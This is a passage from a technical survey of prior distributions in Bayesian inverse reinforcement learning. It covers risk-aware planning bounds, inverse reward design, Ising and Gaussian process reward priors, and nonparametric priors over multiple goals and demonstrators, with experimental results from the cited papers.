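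If the demonstrator could easily have visited a state but took another route, her choice is evidence against that state, though the evidence may be weak. Bajgar and colleagues built a small gridworld in which the apprentice knows every reward almost exactly, except for one tile on the shortest path to the goal. The prior for that tile has mean −1 and standard deviation 10, and the single demonstration is consistent with either crossing it or going around. Under the posterior mean, crossing has a Q-value of 8.0 and going around has 5.2, so the apprentice crosses. When it plans instead for the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the apprentice goes around.

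### Planning for bad cases

The posterior over rewards can be used to estimate how bad a policy might be before changing it. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) draw reward functions from the posterior, compute the policy's loss under each one, and sort the results. The value at risk is the loss that a fraction α of the samples does not exceed. Because the number of samples is limited, they report a slightly higher loss from the sorted list, chosen to bound the value at risk with 95% confidence.

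Their prior is uniform over feature weights whose absolute values sum to 1. Without a restriction like this, rescaling the rewards could make the loss any size. They leave other priors to future work.

In 200 random gridworlds, a single demonstration gave an average bound of 0.94 at α = 0.95, and the bound held 98% of the time across the numbers of demonstrations tested. An earlier theoretical guarantee would have needed 23,146 demonstrations for the same bound. The test was favourable, however, because the true weights came from the same set as the prior. When the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time and the observer assumed a β of 50, the bounds often fell below the true loss.

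Brown and Niekum ranked driving policies more accurately with bounds based on the posterior than with a purely worst-case bound. They gave their method one demonstration of safe driving in a simulator and three policies to rank: a safe one, one that stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. The posterior-based bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 respectively, which is the right order. The worst-case bound, calculated from the most damaging possible reward weights, put the safe policy last because that policy kept to the right-hand lane more than the demonstrator had.

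An apprentice can use the same quantity to decide when to ask for help. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) again use a uniform prior. Their apprentice requests a demonstration in the state where the MAP policy has the highest value at risk, and stops asking once the value at risk is below a chosen threshold in every state.

Choosing a policy to minimise value at risk is computationally intractable in general, and the measure ignores how bad the cases beyond the cut-off are. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases. Their method, BROIL, solves

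$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\rho(\pi,R)\big],$$

where $\rho(\pi,R)$ is the policy's expected return under reward $R$. Setting λ to 1 gives the mean-reward policy, and setting it to 0 gives a policy concerned only with bad cases. If one describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, its return is linear in those frequencies, and the whole problem becomes a linear program. A laptop can solve it for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

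One of their experiments uses no demonstrations, so the prior alone determines the result. A factory must decide whether to replace parts in a machine that ages through four states. The cost of replacement has a normal prior, and the cost of doing nothing has a gamma prior with a low mean but a long tail that grows as the machine ages. The mean-reward policy never replaces anything. The policy for λ = 0 and α = 0.99, which plans for the worst 1%, always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes replaces them in the two states before it. The mean-reward policy depends only on the average costs, while the worst-case policy depends on the shape of the prior's tail, which usually has the least evidence behind it.

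*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) applies the same objective to policies trained by reinforcement learning, using a posterior inferred from preferences between trajectories. It reports the largest benefit when there are so few demonstrations that the reward is very ambiguous.

### Worst cases need a reference point

A cautious apprentice, which picks the action with the best worst case, may change its choice when a constant is added to one of the possible rewards, whereas an apprentice that plans for the mean reward will not. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and the apprentice must choose between actions $a$ and $b$. Under the first reward they are worth 3 and 1, and under the second 0 and 1. The worst case is 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so the cautious apprentice picks $b$. Adding 5 to both values under the second reward makes them 5 and 6.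 The worst cases are then 3 and 1, so it picks $a$. The mean favours $a$ both times. In a task that never ends, demonstrations cannot reveal such a constant, so the prior determines which reward counts as the worst case.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran into this difficulty in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their observer sees no demonstrations, only a reward function that a designer wrote with certain training environments in mind. They treat it as evidence about what she wants. If $\tilde w$ are the weights she wrote and $w$ the weights she intends, they assume

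$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ are the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in training. Weights that would have made no difference in training remain as probable as the prior made them. The paper leaves the prior $P(w)$ general, and warns that the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward.

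The test environment, Lavaland, contains lava that the designer forgot about when she wrote the reward. A robot that optimizes that reward as written may drive through the lava. The inverse reward design robot samples weights from the posterior, plans for the worst case among them, and mostly avoids the lava, even when no sensor reading identifies it.

To make this work, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose a baseline to compare each reward with. They tried fixing the value of the starting state at zero, fixing the value of the average training behaviour at zero, and correcting for the total reward available in the environment. Using the average training behaviour worked best, and they attribute this to the similarity between the training and test environments. Results also improved when the robot took the worst case separately at each time step. When the worst case is taken over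 a whole trajectory, a single sampled reward has to give a low value to every kind of terrain at once, and a small sample may not contain one that does.

Brown and colleagues offer a related remedy that replaces the return with the difference between the apprentice's return and the demonstrator's, so any constant cancels. This changes behaviour in a gridworld where one demonstration suggests that red cells are worse than white ones but doesn't show by how much. The most cautious policy under the original return takes a short cut through a red cell, because the white cells may carry a high penalty too and the detour is longer. The policy avoids red cells altogether when its return is measured relative to that of the demonstrator, who never entered one.

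### The rules on random gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared planning for the mean with planning for the worst 10% of cases on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds. They drew each reward from a normal distribution with mean −1, which they also used as the prior, and gave the apprentice five demonstrations of at most five steps. They computed the posterior both with ValueWalk, an MCMC sampler that serves as the reference, and with QVIRL, their faster variational approximation. A score of 0 is the return of a random policy under the true reward, and 100 is the best possible return. Scores under the posterior can exceed 100 because some rewards in the posterior allow higher returns than the true one.

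| Policy | True reward | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, worst 10% | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With the reference sampler, caution made no detectable difference to the true return, given standard errors of 1.8 and 1.3. It lowered the average return under the posterior by 4.4 points and raised the return in the worst tenth by 2.2, which is no larger than the standard errors of the two scores. With QVIRL, caution lowered the average return by 16.8 points and raised the return in the worst tenth by 0.7. Bajgar and colleagues suspect that QVIRL's approximation is less accurate in the tails of the posterior than at its mean, and a cautious rule relies on the tails.

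The setting is favorable to both rules because the prior has the right mean and spread. However, the prior ignores how the gridworlds were made. Episodes end in the tenth of states with the highest rewards, so an observer who knew this would expect high rewards in terminal states.

The last row of the table shows how much the apprentice still does not know. Under the posterior's worst cases, the truly optimal policy scores worse than a random policy does on the true reward. This is because it crosses states whose rewards the demonstrations, which cover at most 25 of the 64 states, left uncertain. A cautious apprentice avoids such states whether they hold lava or, in the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give, a giant pot of gold.

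## Priors that link the rewards of similar states

Under an independent prior, learning the reward of one patch of lava does not directly change the estimate for the next patch. Demonstrations can still link two estimates, because the demonstrator's choices depend on long-run values that each combine several rewards. But a state that played no part in her choices keeps its prior mean, however closely it resembles a familiar one. A prior that links similar states lets the apprentice use evidence about familiar states to estimate that state's reward, provided that the prior's measure of similarity matches the demonstrator's preferences.

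### The Ising prior

Ramachandran and Amir took their example of such a prior from the physics of magnets, where the Ising model describes particles that tend to line up with their neighbours:

$$p(R)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')\in\mathcal N}R(s)R(s')-H\sum_s R(s)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the set of neighbouring pairs of states, $J$ sets the strength of the coupling, $H$ pushes all rewards up or down, and $Z$ normalises the density. With the signs as printed, the rewards of neighbouring states tend to agree when $J$ is negative, and a positive $H$ favours low rewards.

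The application was a set of adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no features describes each state, including whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in one feature. Neighbours often have similar rewards because many features are irrelevant at any given moment. For example, a locked door does not change the reward for picking up the treasure.

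Ramachandran and Amir generated dungeons filled with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, and compared the Ising prior with independent uniform and Gaussian priors on games of 10 to 1,000 states. They report that the Ising prior did significantly better. They plot reward error to support this, but don't give tabulated numbers, values for $J$ and $H$, or a matching plot of policy loss. The rewards came from the dungeons' contents and not from the prior, which is a strength of the test.

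The formula favours large rewards as well as similar ones. Suppose two neighbours have rewards between −1 and 1, with $J=-1$ and $H=0$. The density is then proportional to $e^{R(s)R(s')}$, which is 2.7 when both rewards are 1. It is 1 when both are 0, and also when one is 1 and the other is 0. If the rewards are unbounded, the density's integral is infinite. If the coupling is weak enough, multiplying the density by an independent Gaussian factor for each state solves both problems and gives a Gaussian prior with correlated rewards. For two states with $J=-0.5$ and Gaussian factors of variance 1, the correlation is 0.5.

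### Linear rewards are a special case

Many IRL methods already link states without an explicit coupling, by making the reward a weighted sum of features, $R(s)=w^\top f(s)$. If the weights have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_w$, the rewards of any two states are jointly Gaussian, with covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(R(s),R(s')\big)=f(s)^\top\,\Sigma_w\,f(s').$$

A kernel is a function that gives the covariance for every pair of inputs, and a Gaussian process is a Gaussian prior over functions defined by a kernel. A linear reward with Gaussian weights is therefore a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. If the rows of a matrix $F$ are the feature vectors of $n$ states, the covariance matrix of their rewards is $F\Sigma_wF^\top$, whose rank is at most the number of features.

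The kernel's low rank is a strong assumption. Choi and Kim's car race has 3,150 states but only five weights, so the rewards of five suitably chosen states determine all the others exactly, and the prior gives zero probability to reward functions outside this five-dimensional family. In their gridworlds, the kernel for two cells equals the variance of a weight if the cells are in the same region and zero otherwise.

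### Gaussian processes in general

A more flexible kernel lets correlation fade gradually with distance. A common choice for states with feature vectors $x$ and $x'$ is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_0^2\exp\Big(-\frac12\sum_d\frac{(x_d-x'_d)^2}{\ell_d^2}\Big).$$

The length scale $\ell_d$ sets how far feature $d$ must change before the reward is likely to be noticeably different. The rewards of two states one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length scales. A very long length scale makes the feature irrelevant. If all the length scales are very short, the prior makes the rewards of states with different features independent Gaussians.

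If the rewards $r$ at some states are known, the best prediction of the reward at a new state $x_*$ is the conditional mean $k_*^\top K^{-1}r$. Here $K$ contains the covariances among the known rewards, and $k_*$ contains their covariances with the reward at $x_*$.

Suppose someone adds a fourth cell to the right end of the corridor after the driver leaves. Unlimited demonstrations from the old corridor narrow a state-only reward to $(c,c,1+c)$, so $c$ and the new cell's reward must be inferred from the prior. The table uses the cell number as the only feature and sets $\sigma_0=1$. Its last column gives the probability density of the reward differences revealed by the demonstrations, relative to their density under independence.

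| Prior | Cells 1 and 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 (never seen) | Relative fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Length scale 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Length scale 1 | −0.55 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Length scale 2 | −1.54 | −0.54 | 0.67 | 0.3 |

With the independent prior or the shortest length scale, the apprentice alternates between cells 3 and 4 to spend every other step in cell 3. With the longer length scales, it stays in cell 4, because the rise in reward from cell 2 to cell 3 suggests that reward keeps rising further right. Staying in cell 4 is a mistake if the driver cares about cell 3 in particular, but correct if she likes being as far right as possible.

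The demonstrations give only a little evidence about the length scale. They favour a length scale of 1 over independence by a factor of 1.6, and more demonstrations would not change that factor because the existing ones already determine every difference between the three rewards.

### Learning the kernel from demonstrations

Real problems have many features. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) use the demonstrations to estimate which features matter, along with the rewards. They use the kernel above, written with a relevance weight $\lambda_d=1/\ell_d^2$ for each feature, so that a weight of zero removes the feature.

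The algorithm begins by choosing a set of inducing points, a limited number of feature vectors that support the whole reward function. Levine and colleagues take every state on the demonstrated paths and add some random ones. Given a guess $u$ for the rewards at these points and a guess $\theta$ for the kernel's parameters, the algorithm fills in the rewards of all states with the conditional mean,

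$$r=K_{r,u}\,K_{u,u}^{-1}\,u,$$

where $K_{r,u}$ contains the covariances between all states and the inducing points, and $K_{u,u}$ those among the inducing points. It then solves the MDP for $r$ and calculates how probable the demonstrations are, using the entropy-regularised demonstrator described earlier. The score for the guess, up to a constant, is

$$\log p(D\mid r)\;-\;\tfrac12\,u^\top K_{u,u}^{-1}u\;-\;\tfrac12\log|K_{u,u}|\;+\;\log p(\theta).$$

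The second term penalises rewards that vary more than the kernel predicts. The third penalises kernels that would allow almost any pattern of rewards. A gradient method adjusts $u$ and $\theta$ together to raise the score. The score can have several peaks, so Levine and colleagues restart the search from random points.

Without a prior on $\theta$, this search can go badly wrong. If all the rewards shrink to zero and the kernel's variance shrinks with them, $|K_{u,u}|$ goes to zero and the third term to infinity. The demonstrations then look like random behaviour, but the loss in fit is finite, so the useless solution wins. The same happens if every relevance weight goes to zero. The prior that prevents this is

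$$\log p(\theta)=-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(K_{u,u}^{-2}\big)-\sum_d\log(1+\lambda_d).$$

Its first term becomes very negative when the rewards at two inducing points are almost perfectly correlated, or when the variance approaches zero. The second pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Levine and colleagues tried several penalties for this purpose and kept the one that worked best. They also treat the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy, so that no two are exact duplicates.

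The inducing points keep computation time down. Inverting $K_{u,u}$ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points, while the time for the kernel calculations grows only linearly with the number of states.

The algorithm outputs a single reward function, based on the most probable combination of $u$ and $\theta$. For a new environment, it again uses the conditional mean and ignores the variance. Levine and colleagues point out that an apprentice could use the variance to avoid unfamiliar states or ask for demonstrations there, but they leave this to future work.

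### Object worlds and highways

Levine and colleagues tested the method on tasks where the reward is not a linear function of the features. Their object world is a 32 by 32 grid containing coloured objects. A cell has a positive reward if it is within 3 cells of an object of one outer colour and within 2 cells of an object of another, a negative reward if it is within range of only the first, and zero otherwise. The remaining colours do not affect the reward. In one version, the features are the distances to the nearest object of each colour. In the other, they are binary indicators of whether each distance is below a threshold, and there are 128 of them when the objects have two inner and two outer colours.

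The main baselines were maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward, the same method with a Laplace prior on the weights, and FIRL, which builds its own features but assumes an optimal demonstrator. The score was policy loss under the true reward, in the training world and in four new worlds with the objects in different places. Each test was repeated in 8 random environments.

With 16 or more example paths of 8 steps, the Gaussian process rewards led to policies about as good as those from the true reward, including in the new worlds. The competing methods improved with more examples but remained worse. With 32 examples, raising the number of colours from 2 to 12 reduced the Gaussian process's performance only slightly. The main paper presents these results as curves.

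The second task was a simulated three-lane highway, where the driver goes as fast as possible but, near a police vehicle, slows to at most twice the speed of traffic. With indicator features, the Gaussian process did modestly better than the linear methods on the training road and much better on new roads. The linear methods had learned incorrect rewards that still produced roughly the right driving on the training road. The Gaussian process also came closest to the intended policy when people supplied the demonstrations.

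The comparison with the linear methods is informative about priors because the linear and nonlinear methods use the same model of the demonstrator and differ mainly in which rewards they allow. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tasks favours the nonlinear method, and they expect linear rewards to do about equally well when good features are known. The nonlinear method also benefited from the kernel used for distance features, which stretches each feature around a learned threshold and so suits a reward that jumps at a distance of 2 or 3 cells.

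### A demonstrator who never errs

In the same year, Qiao and Beling, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, showed that a Gaussian prior makes the MAP reward easy to compute if the demonstrator is always optimal and the observer knows her whole policy. The likelihood is then 1 for rewards that satisfy Ng and Russell's linear inequalities and 0 for all others. With prior mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the MAP reward minimises

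$$\tfrac12(r-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)$$

subject to strict versions of those inequalities and to bounds on the rewards. This is a convex quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably because it has no false optima. The covariance can link states in any way without making the problem harder in kind.

The MAP reward depends heavily on the prior mean $\mu$. If $\mu$ already satisfies the inequalities, the MAP reward is $\mu$, and the demonstrations leave the estimate unchanged. If it does not, the program moves towards the nearest point on the boundary, where at least one observed action is no better than an alternative. In the corridor, an observer who expected the driver to like cell 1 might use a prior with independent rewards, variance 1 and mean (1, 0, 0). The nearest point is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), a constant reward under which every policy is optimal. Because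 the inequalities are strict, a solver can approach this point but never reach it. A prior mean of zero leads to zero rewards everywhere. Qiao and Beling do not give the mean they used.

For incomplete or noisy observations, they replace the hard constraints. Each observed choice counts as evidence that its action beats each alternative, with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference in Q-values:

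$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\Phi_N\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Every action has its own Gaussian process over states, uncorrelated with the others. In the rewired corridor, such a prior would link the driver's liking for "right" in neighbouring cells but would not connect "right" with "left".

Qiao and Beling compared both methods with Ng and Russell's on gridworlds. Given the complete policy, all three methods found rewards whose optimal policy matched it. They then measured how long a reinforcement learner took to find that policy from each reward. On a 30 by 30 grid, the averages were 35 seconds with the Gaussian process reward, 64 with the quadratic program and 75 with Ng and Russell's method. They suspect that the Gaussian process rewards guide the learner along the way, as reward shaping can.

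In the gridworlds, with 5 to 100 observed trajectories, the apprentice reached the goal more often using the Gaussian process reward than using Ng and Russell's, and the gap was widest when observations were few. In another test, an underpowered car had to rock its way out of a valley. The observer saw choices in half of the states, and the car escaped about as quickly with the predicted reward as with the true one. Both tests show that interpolation between observed states can work, but the gridworld comparison changed both the prior and the likelihood, so it does not isolate the benefit of the correlations.

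### Adding a layer

A kernel based on distance fails when similar feature vectors have very different rewards. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) includes such a case, the binary world, where every cell is randomly red or blue. A cell is worth +1 if the 3 by 3 block around it has exactly four blue cells, −1 if it has five, and 0 otherwise. Its features are the nine colours in that block. If the block has four blue cells, changing any one of the five red cells to blue turns the reward from +1 to −1, and changing any one of the blue cells to red turns it to 0. A smooth kernel that relies on these nearest neighbours will predict the wrong sign.

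A count of the blue cells would make the problem simple. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) try to learn such summaries by stacking two Gaussian processes. The upper one turns the original features into hidden features, and the lower one turns those into rewards. States that are far apart in the original features can be close together in the hidden ones, so the original distances no longer determine how similar two states are under the prior.

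In the binary world, the one-layer method of Levine and colleagues and the two-layer version both did well in the worlds used for demonstrations, but the two-layer version did significantly better in new ones. It also had lower policy loss in the object world, and on a simulated highway it had the lowest loss and broke the speed limit least often. Some of the improvement may come from the different method of inference that Jin and colleagues used. Their predictions for new environments again use point estimates instead of a distribution over rewards.

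Wulfmeier and colleagues use a neural network for the reward and argue that Gaussian processes become impractical for complicated rewards, which require more inducing points. They penalise large network weights, which amounts to MAP estimation with a Gaussian prior on the weights. This prior takes little computation to use, but it shows much less clearly than a Gaussian process prior which states the observer expects to have similar rewards.

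Experts seldom visit states with low reward, so all of these models have little data from which to infer the rewards there. The Gaussian process method of Lee, Choi and Oh therefore also accepts demonstrations of what not to do.

### Kernels for a lander, a highway and two video games

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues applied Gaussian process priors to larger problems and computed a full approximate posterior over rewards. These problems included Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags, and Highway, a driving simulator. The Lunar Lander state consists of eight numbers, and the Highway state lists the positions and speeds of the nearest vehicles. For both, the prior has a mean of −1 everywhere and a kernel with one length scale per feature, where the features include the action. The prior's standard deviation starts at 50 for Lunar Lander and 1 for Highway, roughly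 matching the size of the rewards.

The length scales start at the typical change in each feature from one time step to the next in the demonstrations. Lunar Lander has 12 features, counting four for the action, and each contributes −½ on average to the kernel's exponent. At the average total of −6, the correlation is about 0.002, so the rewards of many successive states are almost uncorrelated under the initial prior. The initial correlation is higher between steps that repeat the same action. Training then adjusts the length scales and the standard deviation along with the posterior.

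For the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, where the input is a stack of four greyscale screens, Bajgar and colleagues set the kernel by hand. It multiplies a measure of action similarity by a weighted mixture of four measures of image similarity. These compare small patches at the same place on the screen, changes in those patches between frames, average brightness over coarser areas, and raw pixels. In Pong, the weights are 0.45 for patches, 0.45 for changes between frames, and 0.05 for each of the others. For Space Invaders, the paper gives only three weights for these four measures: 0.25, 0.35 and 0.05. The length scales come partly from the demonstrations, and the kernel stays fixed during training.

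| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
| QVIRL, with the Gaussian process prior | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 |
| IQ-Learn, a point estimate of Q-values | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 |
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 |

Each method learned from 20 demonstrated games. The scores show that a Bayesian method with this prior can compete with a strong non-Bayesian one on raw images. They are much weaker evidence of whether the prior describes rewards in these games well, because the apprentice played the same game as the demonstrator. In the same game, the apprentice needs to rank actions correctly, and the part of the reward that the demonstrations don't determine hardly matters.

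### What a kernel fixes in advance

The prior has a permanent influence even when the length scales are learned. Suppose the reward $R$ on state-action pairs has a Gaussian process prior with kernel $k$, and $R'$ is $R$ shaped with a random potential drawn from another Gaussian process, independent of $R$. Then $R'$ also has a Gaussian process prior, and its kernel is $k$ plus the covariance of the shaping term. Shaping leaves the informed part $\phi$ unchanged, so $R$ and $R'$ give every set of demonstrations the same probability. Data from the original environment therefore can't determine which of the two kernels to use, however much of it there is. Yet the two kernels can lead to different reward predictions for unfamiliar states and different behaviour when the environment changes.

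Training can learn only how the advantages of actions vary with the features. The kernel then extends that pattern to the value of being in each state, where it cannot be checked against the demonstrations. With state-only rewards, the demonstrations leave less of the reward open, but the length scale can still determine where the apprentice ends up, as the fourth cell of the corridor shows.

Tests in new environments are the most useful evidence about kernels. Levine and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both ran such tests in simulated worlds, changing the layout but keeping the same features and true reward function. None of the kernels they tried could have taken account of a new object whose colour was not among the features. One way to address this limitation is to put a prior on the features themselves.

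Bajgar and colleagues report no experiment that swaps or removes parts of the kernel while holding the rest of the method fixed. Their additional experiments vary β and the approximations used in inference, so it is unknown whether the motion component matters in Pong or whether an independent prior would have scored as well. Levine and colleagues come closest to such a test by comparing linear and Gaussian process rewards, on small simulated tasks that they chose because linear rewards would struggle.

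## Priors over the number of goals, features and demonstrators

The priors described so far all assume that a single reward function explains the demonstrations. This assumption is wrong if the demonstrations come from several people who want different things, or from one person who pursues several goals in turn. The observer usually doesn't know how many people or goals there are.

Pooling the data can hide the mistake. Suppose a second driver in the corridor wants cell 1 as much as the first wants cell 3, and the observer mixes equal numbers of presses from both in every cell. The share of "right" presses is then 43% in cell 1, 50% in cell 2 and 57% in cell 3. With β = 4, the state-only reward that fits these shares is (0.15, 0, 0.15), up to a constant. It describes a driver who slightly dislikes the middle of the corridor, which neither driver does. The shares also pass the earlier check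 for state-only rewards. Only the correlation between a driver's presses shows that there are two drivers, because someone who has just gone left twice will probably go left again. To use that evidence, the observer needs a prior over ways of dividing the demonstrations into groups.

### The Chinese restaurant process

The usual choice is the Chinese restaurant process, named after a restaurant with unlimited tables where each new customer tends to join a busy one. Items arrive one at a time, and item $i$ chooses a group with probabilities

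$$P(\text{join group } j)=\frac{n_j}{i-1+\eta},\qquad P(\text{start a new group})=\frac{\eta}{i-1+\eta},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of items already in group $j$ and η is the concentration parameter. Take η = 1, and suppose the first three trajectories form a group of two and a group of one. The fourth joins the larger group with probability 1/2, joins the smaller with probability 1/4, and starts its own with probability 1/4. The order of arrival does not affect the probability of the final grouping, so an algorithm can treat any item as the last to arrive.

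Each group then gets its own reward function, drawn from a base distribution, which can be any prior for a single reward. Statisticians call this combination a Dirichlet process mixture. (A Dirichlet prior can also serve a different purpose. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, put one on the reward values themselves, which they treat as shares of a fixed total.)

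After seeing a new trajectory, the observer applies Bayes' rule and multiplies each probability by a likelihood. Suppose nine trajectories already belong to a driver who wants cell 3, η is 1, and the base distribution gives equal chances to wanting cell 3 and wanting cell 1. Before the observer sees any of the tenth trajectory, the probability that it starts a new group is 10%. If it begins with "left" in cell 3, the probability rises to 28%, since the first driver makes that mistake 12% of the time. If two more "left" presses follow, in cells 2 and 1, it rises to 96%.

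### Goals pursued in turn

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group single actions. Each group has a subgoal, which is one state with a positive reward, while every other state has a reward of zero. The demonstrator picks each action with the Boltzmann probability for its group's subgoal. A sampler alternates between reassigning actions to groups and redrawing the subgoals. (The published formula for redrawing a subgoal adds up the likelihoods of the group's actions, where Bayes' rule calls for their product.)

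Their prior allows only subgoals that the demonstrator visited. This saves computation, because the algorithm can solve the MDP once for each candidate before sampling starts, but the prior gives zero probability to a goal she tried and failed to reach. As with other state-only rewards, an apprentice that infers that cell 3 is a subgoal can replan after the rewiring.

Michini and How ran three tests on a 20×20 grid with walls, where a move succeeds with probability 0.7. They counted the demonstrator's actions that the learned policy failed to reproduce and averaged this count over 25 runs.

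In the first test, the demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn, and the sampler's most probable subgoals matched all three within 100 iterations. The second test used a single reward based on distances to six landmarks, so the subgoal model was wrong. The other methods tested were Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, maximum margin planning, and Ramachandran and Amir's method. All of them reached the same minimum error, Ramachandran and Amir's method after about 100 iterations and the others within 20. The third test was a circuit through four subgoals that ended where it began. The subgoal method recovered all four locations, but the other three methods never converged on a good policy.

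Michini and How acknowledge that methods allowing only one reward per state were bound to fail on the circuit, and note that a single reward could explain it if the reward included a temporal element. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) develops this alternative by inferring one reward that depends on the history as well as the current state.

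The Chinese restaurant process ignores the order of the actions, so the posterior identifies subgoals without indicating which one an apprentice should visit next. Michini and How suggest that the apprentice could follow the subgoals in the order of the demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) later built on their method and adapted the partition of the states or the data to the task.

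### Which goals people attribute to others

People face the same problem when they watch someone change direction, which could be a new goal, a planned stop or a mistake. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested which prior best predicts their judgements. Participants watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a small maze. The researchers compared their ratings with Bayesian inference under three priors:

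- The alien has one fixed goal, and any detour is noise.
- The alien may switch to a different goal after each action, with a fixed probability.
- The alien has one final goal but may visit a subgoal on the way.

They also tested a heuristic that looks only at the latest move. It is the changing-goals prior with the switching probability set to 1.

In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations of an alien, with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was at that moment. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths to one goal, then predicted whether the alien would take a direct route from a new starting point or go through an apparent subgoal.

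| Prior | Correlation, current goal | Correlation, earlier goal | Correlation, route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goals model fitted best in the first two experiments, and the subgoals model fitted best in the third. The heuristic fitted almost as well in the first experiment because most paths headed clearly towards one goal. It failed when the alien walked around a wall even though a gap offered a shorter way to goal B. In those cases, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest moves were equally consistent with both.

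The fixed-goal and subgoal priors did poorly in the second experiment because they attribute the same final goal to every point on a path. In the third, the fixed-goal prior always predicted the direct route. The changing-goals prior treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and so predicted more such changes. People were more confident that there was a subgoal when the detour was longer, and when paths from different starting points passed through the same spot.

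In each experiment, the prior that best matched people's judgements also gave the highest probability to the aliens' movements, so an observer could have chosen it from the movements alone. Its log-likelihood was higher than the next-best prior's by about 10 in the first experiment, 28 in the second and 58 in the third. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that people infer the kind of goal along with the goal itself.

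The fit depends on parameters that the researchers tuned to each experiment. The best switching probability was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second, even though both used the same set of paths. No single setting therefore describes how people judged both. The participants all came from one university's subject pool, and the tasks were simple mazes. Still, the results count mildly against Michini and How's prior as a model of how people think. That prior, much like the latest-move heuristic, doesn't require an action to share a goal with the one before it, whereas people expected goals to persist.

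### Several demonstrators

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, group whole trajectories and assume the reward is fixed within each trajectory. The base distribution is one of the independent priors described earlier, either uniform or normal. They compare this model with Bayesian IRL run separately on each trajectory, and with a clustering method by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues in which the user sets the maximum number of groups.

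On 8×8 gridworlds with three true reward functions, grouping brought little benefit when there were few trajectories per demonstrator. With more trajectories, both clustering methods beat separate inference, and the Dirichlet process did better than the other method whether that method's maximum was three, six or nine groups. A simulated highway gave more precise results, using three drivers who each supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. Two drivers liked speed, one in the left lane and one in the right, and the third drove slowly and liked collisions.

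| Method | Policy loss | Groups found | Policy loss for a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inference | 0.52 | n/a | 0.41 |
| Clustering, at most 3 groups | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| Clustering, at most 6 groups | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform base | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal base | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

The rival clustering method did worst when its maximum number of clusters was the true number. Choi and Kim attribute this to a search that got stuck in a poor local solution, so the large gap between the two clustering methods mostly comes from their algorithms. The comparison with separate inference is a better guide to the prior's effect, which was to reduce policy loss by about a third. The shape of the base distribution made almost no difference.

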